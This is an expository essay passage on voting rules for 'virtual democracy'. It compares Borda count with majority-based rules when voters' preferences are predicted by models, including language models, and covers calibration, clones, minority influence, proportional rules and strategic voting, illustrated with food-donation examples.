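Language models don't automatically supply probabilities of this quality. Probabilities estimated by asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the share of each answer can be overconfident. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude repeated the same vote for more than 99% of the respondents, so nearly all of these shares would be 0 or 1, although about 15% of its predictions were wrong. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) averages the predicted probabilities, then fits a linear correction to observed population data. Virtual democracy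 rarely has such data, because it exists to avoid collecting real votes.

### The 70–30 majority again

In the profile where majority-based rules fail, 70 of 100 voters rank a just above b, and the other 30 rank b first and a last. The table shows four ways of counting, with ten options and φ = 0.5.

| What is counted | Average lead of a over b |
|---|---|
| True rankings | 40 votes |
| One predicted ranking per voter | −6 votes |
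| Probabilities that treat every true ranking as equally likely in advance | −16 votes |
| Probabilities based on the two rankings these voters hold | 40 votes |

The third row uses the most obvious way to get probabilities from a predicted ranking, inverting the Mallows model. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, the true ranking follows a Mallows distribution centred on the predicted one. The software should then assign a probability of 66.7% to the predicted order of two neighbouring options and 99.2% to that of the first and last options. Over all possible voters, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

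In this electorate, counting predicted probabilities makes the result worse. The 70 voters hold a narrow preference that the software often gets wrong, and even its correct predictions now usually count for only a fraction of a vote. The 30 voters still count almost fully. Procaccia and Shah found a similar shift towards Borda count. When Mallows noise is very high, the ranking with the fewest expected disagreements depends on the Borda points in the central rankings as well as on the head-to-head votes.

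For the last row, suppose the software has learned from everybody's answers that these voters hold one of two rankings, and in what proportion. The predicted place of a then usually reveals a voter's group. If a is in place r, the odds that the voter belongs to the larger group are

(7/3) × 2^(11 − 2r)

This gives a probability of 99.9% if a is first, 82% if it is fifth and 0.5% if it is last. The sum of these probabilities over the 100 voters averages exactly 70 votes for a, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even if the software wrongly assumed that the groups were equally large, a would still get about 68 votes.

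So the failure that Kahng and colleagues proved comes partly from reducing each prediction to a single ranking, since the predictions in the last three rows are equally noisy. But fixing it requires knowing which rankings occur in this electorate, which a general estimate of φ doesn't provide.

With the probabilities in the last row, Borda count also elects b, as it does with the true rankings. In a large electorate, each rule picks the same winner from the probabilities as from the true rankings, unless the contest is close. Someone with good probabilities would therefore have less reason to choose Borda count for its robustness, and would have to decide whether a or b ought to win.

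It is hard to know in advance whether predictions deserve this much trust. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, study how much misplaced trust can worsen the outcome when the rankings are known and only the utilities are predicted. They measure how many times greater the best option's total utility can be than the winner's. With rankings alone, the best possible guarantee on this ratio grows like m², where m is the number of options. A rule that relies heavily on the predictions can improve the guarantee to the order of m if they are correct, but it worsens to the order of m³ if they are wrong. For ten options, ignoring constants, the guarantee is 100 with rankings alone, 10 with correct predictions and 1,000 with wrong ones.

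### The expected winner and the most probable winner

When voters choose between two options, the one with more expected votes may not be more likely to win. Suppose one voter certainly prefers x to y, and each of two others independently has a 28% chance of preferring x. Then x has 1 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 1.56 expected votes and y has 1.44. But y wins the majority whenever both uncertain voters prefer it, which happens with probability 0.72², or about 52%.

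With more options, the one with the highest expected score may never win. Ping and Stoyanovich (2023), in *Most Expected Winner*, give an example with a single voter, who is equally likely to hold the rankings b, a, c, d; c, a, b, d; and d, a, b, c. Option a has the highest average score, with 2 Borda points in every case, but it never wins because another option always gets 3.

Ping and Stoyanovich prefer the option with the highest expected score to the most probable winner, partly because choosing by probability of winning ignores how well an option does when it loses. They also show that choosing the option with the highest expected score minimises expected regret, the average gap between the chosen option's score and the highest score. But if robustness in virtual democracy means matching the result of the true rankings, the most probable winner is by definition the best choice.

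The option most likely to win is much harder to find than the one with the highest expected score. According to Ping and Stoyanovich, earlier work proved that calculating exact winning probabilities is intractable in general under plurality, Borda count, Copeland's method and Bucklin's rule. The running time of their own exact method grows exponentially with the number of voters. Calculating expected scores under Mallows models takes time that grows only linearly with the number of voters and at most with the fourth power of the number of options. The Kemeny rule stays hard to compute even when all the expected margins are known, because the software still has to search through possible orders.

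Approximate answers may be enough. If the rule is quick to apply, the software can draw 1,000 complete sets of rankings from the voters' distributions, apply the rule to each and count how often each option wins. If the probabilities are right, this estimates an option's chance of winning to within about three percentage points.

Probabilities don't remove the need to choose a rule, either. Ping and Stoyanovich computed the expected winner among 200 films from the incomplete preferences of 6,040 people. *American Beauty* won under plurality and *Star Wars* under Borda count.

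Bayesian voting rules take a different approach and derive the rule from the noise. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014) proposes choosing the option with the lowest expected loss given the votes. Xia, in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules*, applies this to a model in which each pair of options has one correct order and the votes are noisy evidence about it. If the loss is the number of options truly better than the winner, the rule chooses the option a with the highest value of

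Σ_c 1/(1 + φ^w(a,c))

where w(a, c) is a's lead over c in votes. Each term is the probability that a is truly better than c.

In the electorate where three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, option a beats both others by one vote and b beats c by five. At φ = 0.5, a scores 1.33 and b scores 1.30, so a, the majority's choice, wins. At φ = 0.9, a scores 1.05 and b scores 1.10, so b, the Borda winner, wins. Xia proves that, in general, the rule approaches Copeland's method as the noise disappears and Borda count as it becomes extreme. With m options, the rule is guaranteed to elect an option that beats all others head to head only if φ is at most 1/(m − 1), which is 0.11 for ten options.

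This way of connecting the two families of rules is appealing and easy to compute, but it assumes that all voters are looking for the same correct answer. In virtual democracy people want different things, so it doesn't justify moving from one rule to the other.

### Hard-to-predict voters lose influence

A voter with a 55% chance of preferring x adds 0.1 to x's expected margin, and a voter with a 95% chance adds 0.9, as much as nine voters at 55%.

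Counting predicted probabilities can be accurate for the group as a whole. Suppose the software gives each of 100 voters a 55% chance of preferring x to y. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 55 of the voters prefer x and 45 prefer y, so x's true lead is about ten votes. The count gives the same lead, because each voter adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 to it. But the count misrepresents some individuals, since a voter who strongly prefers y still adds 0.1 to x's lead.

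Individuals can even lose all influence while the total stays correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) notes that a correct probability based on any summary of the data is calibrated, however much the summary leaves out. In the 70–30 electorate, the software could give every voter a 70% chance of preferring a. The expected count would be exactly right, but no voter's own preference would affect their contribution to it.

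Counting probabilities can also widen inequalities in influence between voters whose models differ in accuracy. Suppose a voter's model is right with probability a, whichever of two options the voter prefers, and the software attaches that same confidence to its prediction. A full predicted vote shifts the margin between the options by an average of 2a − 1 votes toward the one the voter really prefers. Counting probabilities shrinks each contribution from one vote to 2a − 1, so the average shift becomes (2a − 1)². It falls from 0.2 to 0.04 for a model with 60% accuracy and from 0.8 to 0.64 for one with 90% accuracy, so the second voter goes from having four times the first voter's influence to having sixteen times. At the lowest and highest accuracies measured in the food-donation project, 56% and 94%, the ratio grows from about 7 to about 54.

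By contrast, the correction for uneven accuracy described earlier equalises people's average influence but adds noise. A designer has to choose between estimating the total as precisely as possible and giving each person an equal say.

Whether the discount is fair also depends on why a prediction is uncertain. If a voter is nearly indifferent and would answer differently tomorrow, a contribution close to zero seems reasonable. It seems much less reasonable if the voter has a firm opinion but answered too few questions or belongs to a group that the software predicts badly. A single probability doesn't distinguish between these cases. In Neruda and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, predicted a zero chance of voting for 61% of respondents, which removed them from the count.

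Predicted probabilities can at least help decide which voters to ask directly. Asking a voter whose preference is predicted with 55% probability removes about five times as much variance from the margin as asking one predicted with 95%, and the person's answer then counts as a full vote.

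## What else the rule must do besides withstand errors

As predictions improve, the choice of a voting rule depends less on errors and more on what people want from any vote. They may want similar cases to get similar decisions, minorities to win sometimes, and honest answers to benefit the people who give them. They may also want to know why a decision was made. Borda count does well on some of these demands and badly on others.

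### When the list of options changes

Suppose half the voters rank five pantries x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Noothigattu and colleagues use these rankings to show that the winner can depend on options that have no chance of winning. The table gives the Borda points from one voter of each kind, first with all five pantries open and then with u and v closed.

| Pantry | All five open | u and v closed |
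|---|---|---|
| x | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| y | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| u | 3 + 1 = 4 | – |
| w | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| v | 2 + 0 = 2 | – |

Borda count sends the food to x on the first day and to y on the second, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Copeland's method also switches from x to y. With five pantries, x beats u and v, y beats only w, and x and y tie. Once u and v close, x beats neither remaining pantry, and y still beats w.

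This matters little in an ordinary election, because the list of options is fixed and the vote happens once. Virtual democracy applies the rule to a new list in every case, because recipients close or can't take a particular food. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that this could lead to "glaringly inconsistent choices". Their summary model prevents the problem under both rules, but a system that keeps individual rankings does not.

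Copeland's failure here depends on the exact tie between x and y. If 51 of 100 voters hold the first ranking, x beats every other pantry head to head, and all majority-based rules choose x from both lists. Borda count still switches, putting x ahead by 302 points to 247 with five pantries and y ahead by 149 to 102 with three. If the majority preferences form a strict order, removing some options doesn't change the order of the rest, so majority-based rules can be inconsistent in this way only if there are ties or cycles.

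Mallows errors weaken this advantage, as the 70–30 profile illustrated, but real software may preserve it. The food-donation models score each pantry separately, so closing u and v doesn't change how any model orders x and y. The predicted majority between x and y may be wrong, but it will be the same on both days.

### Near-duplicates

Adding a near-copy of an existing option can also change the result. Suppose three voters prefer pantry a and two prefer pantry b, so a wins under both Borda count and majority-based rules. Then b opens a second branch, c, next door, and everyone ranks it just below b. Three voters now rank the pantries a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, as in the electorate of five from earlier sections, and b wins under Borda count by 7 points to 6. An organisation could therefore attract more donations by registering twice. Under a majority-based rule a still wins, because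 it beats each branch by three votes to two.

Options that every voter ranks side by side are called clones. Borda count is not independent of clones, and *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) argues that this matters for votes on AI responses, which are easy to copy and slightly alter. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard way of training a chatbot's scoring model has the same weakness, using an example in which adding a duplicate changes the Borda winner.

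Among majority-based rules, ranked pairs and Schulze's method are independent of clones, but Copeland's method is not. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all three tie under Copeland's method with one win each. Adding a copy of b that everyone ranks just below b gives a and b a second win each, so c drops out of the tie.

Exact clones are rare among real options, so *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) considers how close two options come to being clones, for instance by how many voters one would have to remove to make them exact clones. But software can turn similar options into exact duplicates. Every model gives the same utility to two pantries with the same values on all seven features, even if the voters could easily tell them apart.

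For chatbot training, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes a weighted method that keeps learned scores stable when someone adds near-duplicate responses, provided that people's preferences change gradually between similar responses. In a vote, a designer could group similar pantries, choose a group first and then choose a pantry within it. Someone would have to decide how similar two pantries must be to share a group, and that decision could determine who gets the food.

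Maskin offers the best defence of Borda count here. He argues that the main reason for a rule to ignore third options is to prevent spoilers, and Borda count prevents the kind he has in mind. In his example, inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich. Under Borda count, Kasich beats Trump by 135 points to 115 for every 100 voters. If Rubio's supporters move him to last place, Kasich still wins, by 160 to 140.

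In the example of the five pantries, half the voters rank u and v between x and y, which Maskin would treat as evidence that they strongly prefer x to y. This is plausible for two unrelated pantries but much less so for a second branch of b, since opening that branch doesn't make b's supporters dislike a any more.

### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority would fare in the self-driving-car system, which averages everyone's weights into one model. They assume two groups whose members agree completely among themselves. Each group has one vector of weights, of length 1, and the features of the options are equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose vectors are at an angle γ then disagree on a share γ/180° of all pairs. If the minority's share of the population is α, the averaged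 vector lies at an angle δ from the majority's, where

tan δ = α sin γ / (1 − α + α cos γ)

and the minority wins a share δ/γ of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most.

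If people can misreport their weights, the minority can pull the average towards itself by exaggerating, but the majority can always respond with weights that bring the average back to what it wants. Feffer and colleagues found that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is an equilibrium, meaning that neither group could gain by changing its report. For a 30% minority, there is an equilibrium as long as the angle between the groups is below about 155°. If the groups are more sharply opposed than that, each keeps having a reason to change its report.

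This is a criticism of averaging, but a separate vote on each pair would be even harsher on minorities. With two options, a 70% majority wins every dispute under both Borda count and majority-based rules, even if everyone is honest. With longer lists, minorities have more influence under Borda count because they can help an option that the majority ranks second. In the earlier 70–30 profile, this was enough to elect the minority's favourite. It doesn't help a minority whose ranking is the exact reverse of the majority's, since Borda count then returns the majority's ranking.

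Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then always prevails. Picking one person at random and following that person's preferences gives the minority influence in exact proportion to its size and gives no one a reason to lie. The usual objection, that this leaves too much to chance, is serious if one draw settles how all cars behave, but less so for a charity that could make a new draw for each of its 1,760 donations in six months.

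### Sharing influence over many decisions

A minority can also get its share without a lottery if the rule keeps track of who has already won. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out that a fixed bloc of 51% of voters wins every decision if each is a separate majority vote. They name virtual democracy as an application, since the same models vote repeatedly. They want any α% of the voters who agree on every decision to approve of at least α% of the results. Voters in their setting approve one or more options instead of ranking them all.

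One of their rules adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing a parliament. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule spreads over voters who approve of the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load on any voter as low as possible, so voters who have won little so far get priority.

Suppose seven voters always approve the nearest pantry and three always approve the poorest. For the first donation, choosing the nearest pantry would give each of its seven supporters a load of 1/7, while choosing the poorest would give each of its three supporters a load of 1/3. The lower load wins, so the nearest pantry gets the donation. It also wins the second, which raises its supporters' loads to 2/7, or 0.29. A third win would raise them to 3/7, or 0.43, so the third donation goes to the poorest pantry, whose supporters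 would each have a load of 0.33. After ten donations, the nearest pantry has won seven times and the poorest three times.

This rule needs no information about future decisions, which suits food donations. Its guarantee covers the group rather than each member, because a decision counts towards the group's share if at least one member approves of it. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters, six of whom approve of c every time. The rule alternates between a and b for ten rounds, and each of the six approves of only five results. Proportional approval voting gives the stronger guarantee that at least one member personally gets the group's full share, but it needs everyone's preferences on all the decisions in advance.

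Proportional rules can make satisfaction more equal while barely lowering the average. Chandak and colleagues applied such rules to ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people had voted on many offices and proposals at once. Proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option each time, and average satisfaction barely fell. They also trained one model per country on the Moral Machine data and used the models' predictions as votes. When the countries' preferences weren't already very similar, proportional rules treated the countries more equally than a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from each country.

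In that experiment each voter was a whole country, so it doesn't show how well proportional rules work when models of individuals are poor. Errors could do a new kind of harm under these rules, because if a model wrongly predicts that a voter approves of a decision, the rule may treat the voter as satisfied by a result they dislike and give them less say next time. The designer must also decide how many of the top options in a predicted ranking count as approved.

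Borda count has no memory of this kind. The food-donation system does let recipients take turns, because its models factor in how long each has waited, but this is different from letting voters take turns. And no counting rule can help people without a vote, such as those who eat the food. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on assigning students to schools, argues that building algorithms from individual preferences may even hinder distributive justice.

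### Equal shares with artificial voters

Majumdar and colleagues tested proportional rules with language models standing in for voters. Their main case was a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on which local projects to fund. Cities usually fund projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. Aarau instead used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that voter supports.

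Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six want a park that costs 90, five of those six also want bicycle racks for 50, and the other four want library books for 40. The usual method funds the park, which leaves too little for the racks or the books. Under equal shares, each voter controls 10, so the park's six supporters have only 60 and cannot fund it. The racks' five supporters can pay 50 and the books' four supporters can pay 40, so the city funds both.

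The researchers gave six language models each voter's background, political interests and opinions on kinds of projects, then asked the models to vote as that person. They measured consistency as how often real and artificial choices agreed in pairwise comparisons. Consistency for individual ballots averaged 5.7% in the actual Aarau vote, compared with 84.5% in American elections. The collective results were much closer, with consistency averaging 69.9% under equal shares and a version of Phragmén's rule, which was 31.6% higher than under the usual method.

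They also removed voters who seemed likely to abstain because of low engagement, low trust or poor digital skills, and replaced them with artificial voters. Under equal shares, replacing 94 of the 126 least engaged voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost consistency than replacing voters chosen at random. On average, the two proportional rules recovered 7.5% more than the usual method.

Majumdar and colleagues urge caution in making this comparison because equal shares funds many more projects. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. Even with 80% of voters absent, equal shares kept 84% of its winners. When the researchers counted only as many winners for equal shares as for the usual method, equal shares' advantage fell from 31.6% to 22.8% in consistency and from 7.5% to 6.7% in recovery.

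I think even the corrected figures reflect the projects more than the predictions. A rule that preserves most of a result when only 6% of individual choices match can't be relying much on accurate models of individuals. A food donation also goes to one recipient and has no price, so there is no equivalent of the cheap projects that made equal shares so stable.

### Strategic answers to training questions

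A voter in virtual democracy can influence many decisions at once by answering the training questions dishonestly. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) notes that people may misstate their preferences to sway a collective choice or to make a good impression. Someone who mainly wants short drives might pick the poorer neighbourhood to look good.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more options and each can win, every voting rule sometimes rewards lying unless it is a dictatorship or uses chance. Borda count makes it easy to gain by ranking a rival falsely low. In the electorate of five, b wins with 7 points to a's 6. If two of the three voters who rank a, b, c claim to rank a, c, b, b drops to 5 points and a wins. A majority-based rule chooses a without any lying, and b's two supporters can't prevent it because they already rank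 a last. In other electorates, majority-based rules reward lies too.

Voting dishonestly is harder through a trained model than on a ballot. If pantry b lies exactly halfway between a and c on every feature, a weighted sum always gives b a utility halfway between theirs, so no set of answers from the voter could make the model rank b last. The voter also has to lie before knowing which pantries will compete, and the same false weights may later produce votes against the voter's real wishes.

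When every decision is between two options and the software takes a separate majority vote on each, lying can't help a voter, because a false vote can only hurt the option they prefer. Averaging the individual models' weights rewards exaggeration even then, which is a reason to keep the models separate. It isn't a reason to choose Borda count for longer lists, though. According to earlier research cited by Feffer and colleagues, Borda count doesn't necessarily solve the problem of strategic voting.

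An alternative is to put an upper limit on what a group can gain by lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a way of learning from groups with different preferences that does this, though it doesn't fully remove the incentive to lie. These results concern what people could gain by lying, and we can't infer from them how many food-bank volunteers would actually try.

### Explaining a decision

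Borda count is easy to explain to a dispatcher, which was part of the reason Kahng and colleagues chose it. In their system, clicking on a recommended recipient shows its average place in the predicted rankings of each stakeholder group. Suppose a recipient is on average 12th for staff, 40th for recipient organisations, 25th for volunteers and 60th for donors. With the groups' voting weights of 46%, 24%, 19% and 11%, the overall average place is

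0.46 × 12 + 0.24 × 40 + 0.19 × 25 + 0.11 × 60 = 26.5

With 380 recipients, this is an average of 353.5 Borda points. The dispatcher can reconstruct the result from four numbers and see which groups like the recommendation least.

The system also shows features on which the recipient stands out, such as being eighth closest by driving distance. Ordinary elections can't offer this, because ballots don't describe the candidates by features. The dispatcher can check these features, but a standout feature isn't necessarily the reason for the high rank. If most voters care little about distance, being eighth closest may have had hardly any effect.

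When one recipient beats all the others, a majority-based rule has an even shorter explanation, which is that against each alternative, the winner ranks higher in more than half the votes. That explains only the winner, but the food-donation system shows twelve recipients in order. If the majorities form a cycle, the explanation must also cover which majority the rule overrode and why. Borda count is also awkward to explain in the example of the five pantries, where the dispatcher would have to tell y that it lost because u and v were open.

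None of these explanations shows whether the models' predictions are accurate. Four average places look equally precise whether the predictions behind them are excellent or close to guesses.

### Choosing a rule before the cases are known

People have to agree on a voting rule before they know which decisions it will make. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) study this problem for a series of decisions between two options. They judge a rule by each voter's chance of getting their preferred result. If nobody's chance is above one half, a rule that always did the opposite would be at least as good for everyone. They therefore call a rule robust if at least one voter's chance is above one half under every probability distribution of people's preferences. This differs from robustness to prediction errors.

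The rule that requires a two-thirds majority for any change fails the test. Suppose nine people vote, and in each decision a random five want the change. Each change needs six votes, so none passes, and only four people get their way each time. Each voter therefore gets their way 44% of the time, but would get it 56% of the time under the opposite rule.

Nakada and colleagues prove that a rule passes for every distribution only if it is a weighted majority vote with no negative weights and no possible ties. Such a rule passes because the winning side always has more than half of the total weight. The weighted average of the voters' chances of being on the winning side is therefore above one half, so at least one voter's chance must be too. If all voters must count equally, only simple majority rule with an odd number of voters qualifies.

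With two options, Borda count and majority-based rules both reduce to simple majority, so the theorem supports them equally. The theorem also allows the unequal group weights in the food-donation system, as long as ties can't occur. But the requirement is modest. A dictatorship meets it because the dictator always gets the preferred result, and a permanent 51% bloc meets it too. The requirement also concerns real votes rather than predicted ones. If all three members of a panel prefer x and the software gets two of them wrong, majority rule chooses y, which none of them prefers.

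For longer lists, choosing the rule in advance supports Maskin's assumption that nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, though a food charity already has a list of its recipients when it chooses a rule. His proof that only Borda count meets his conditions assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the proof to a finite number of voters by adding the condition that a small change in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the result too much.
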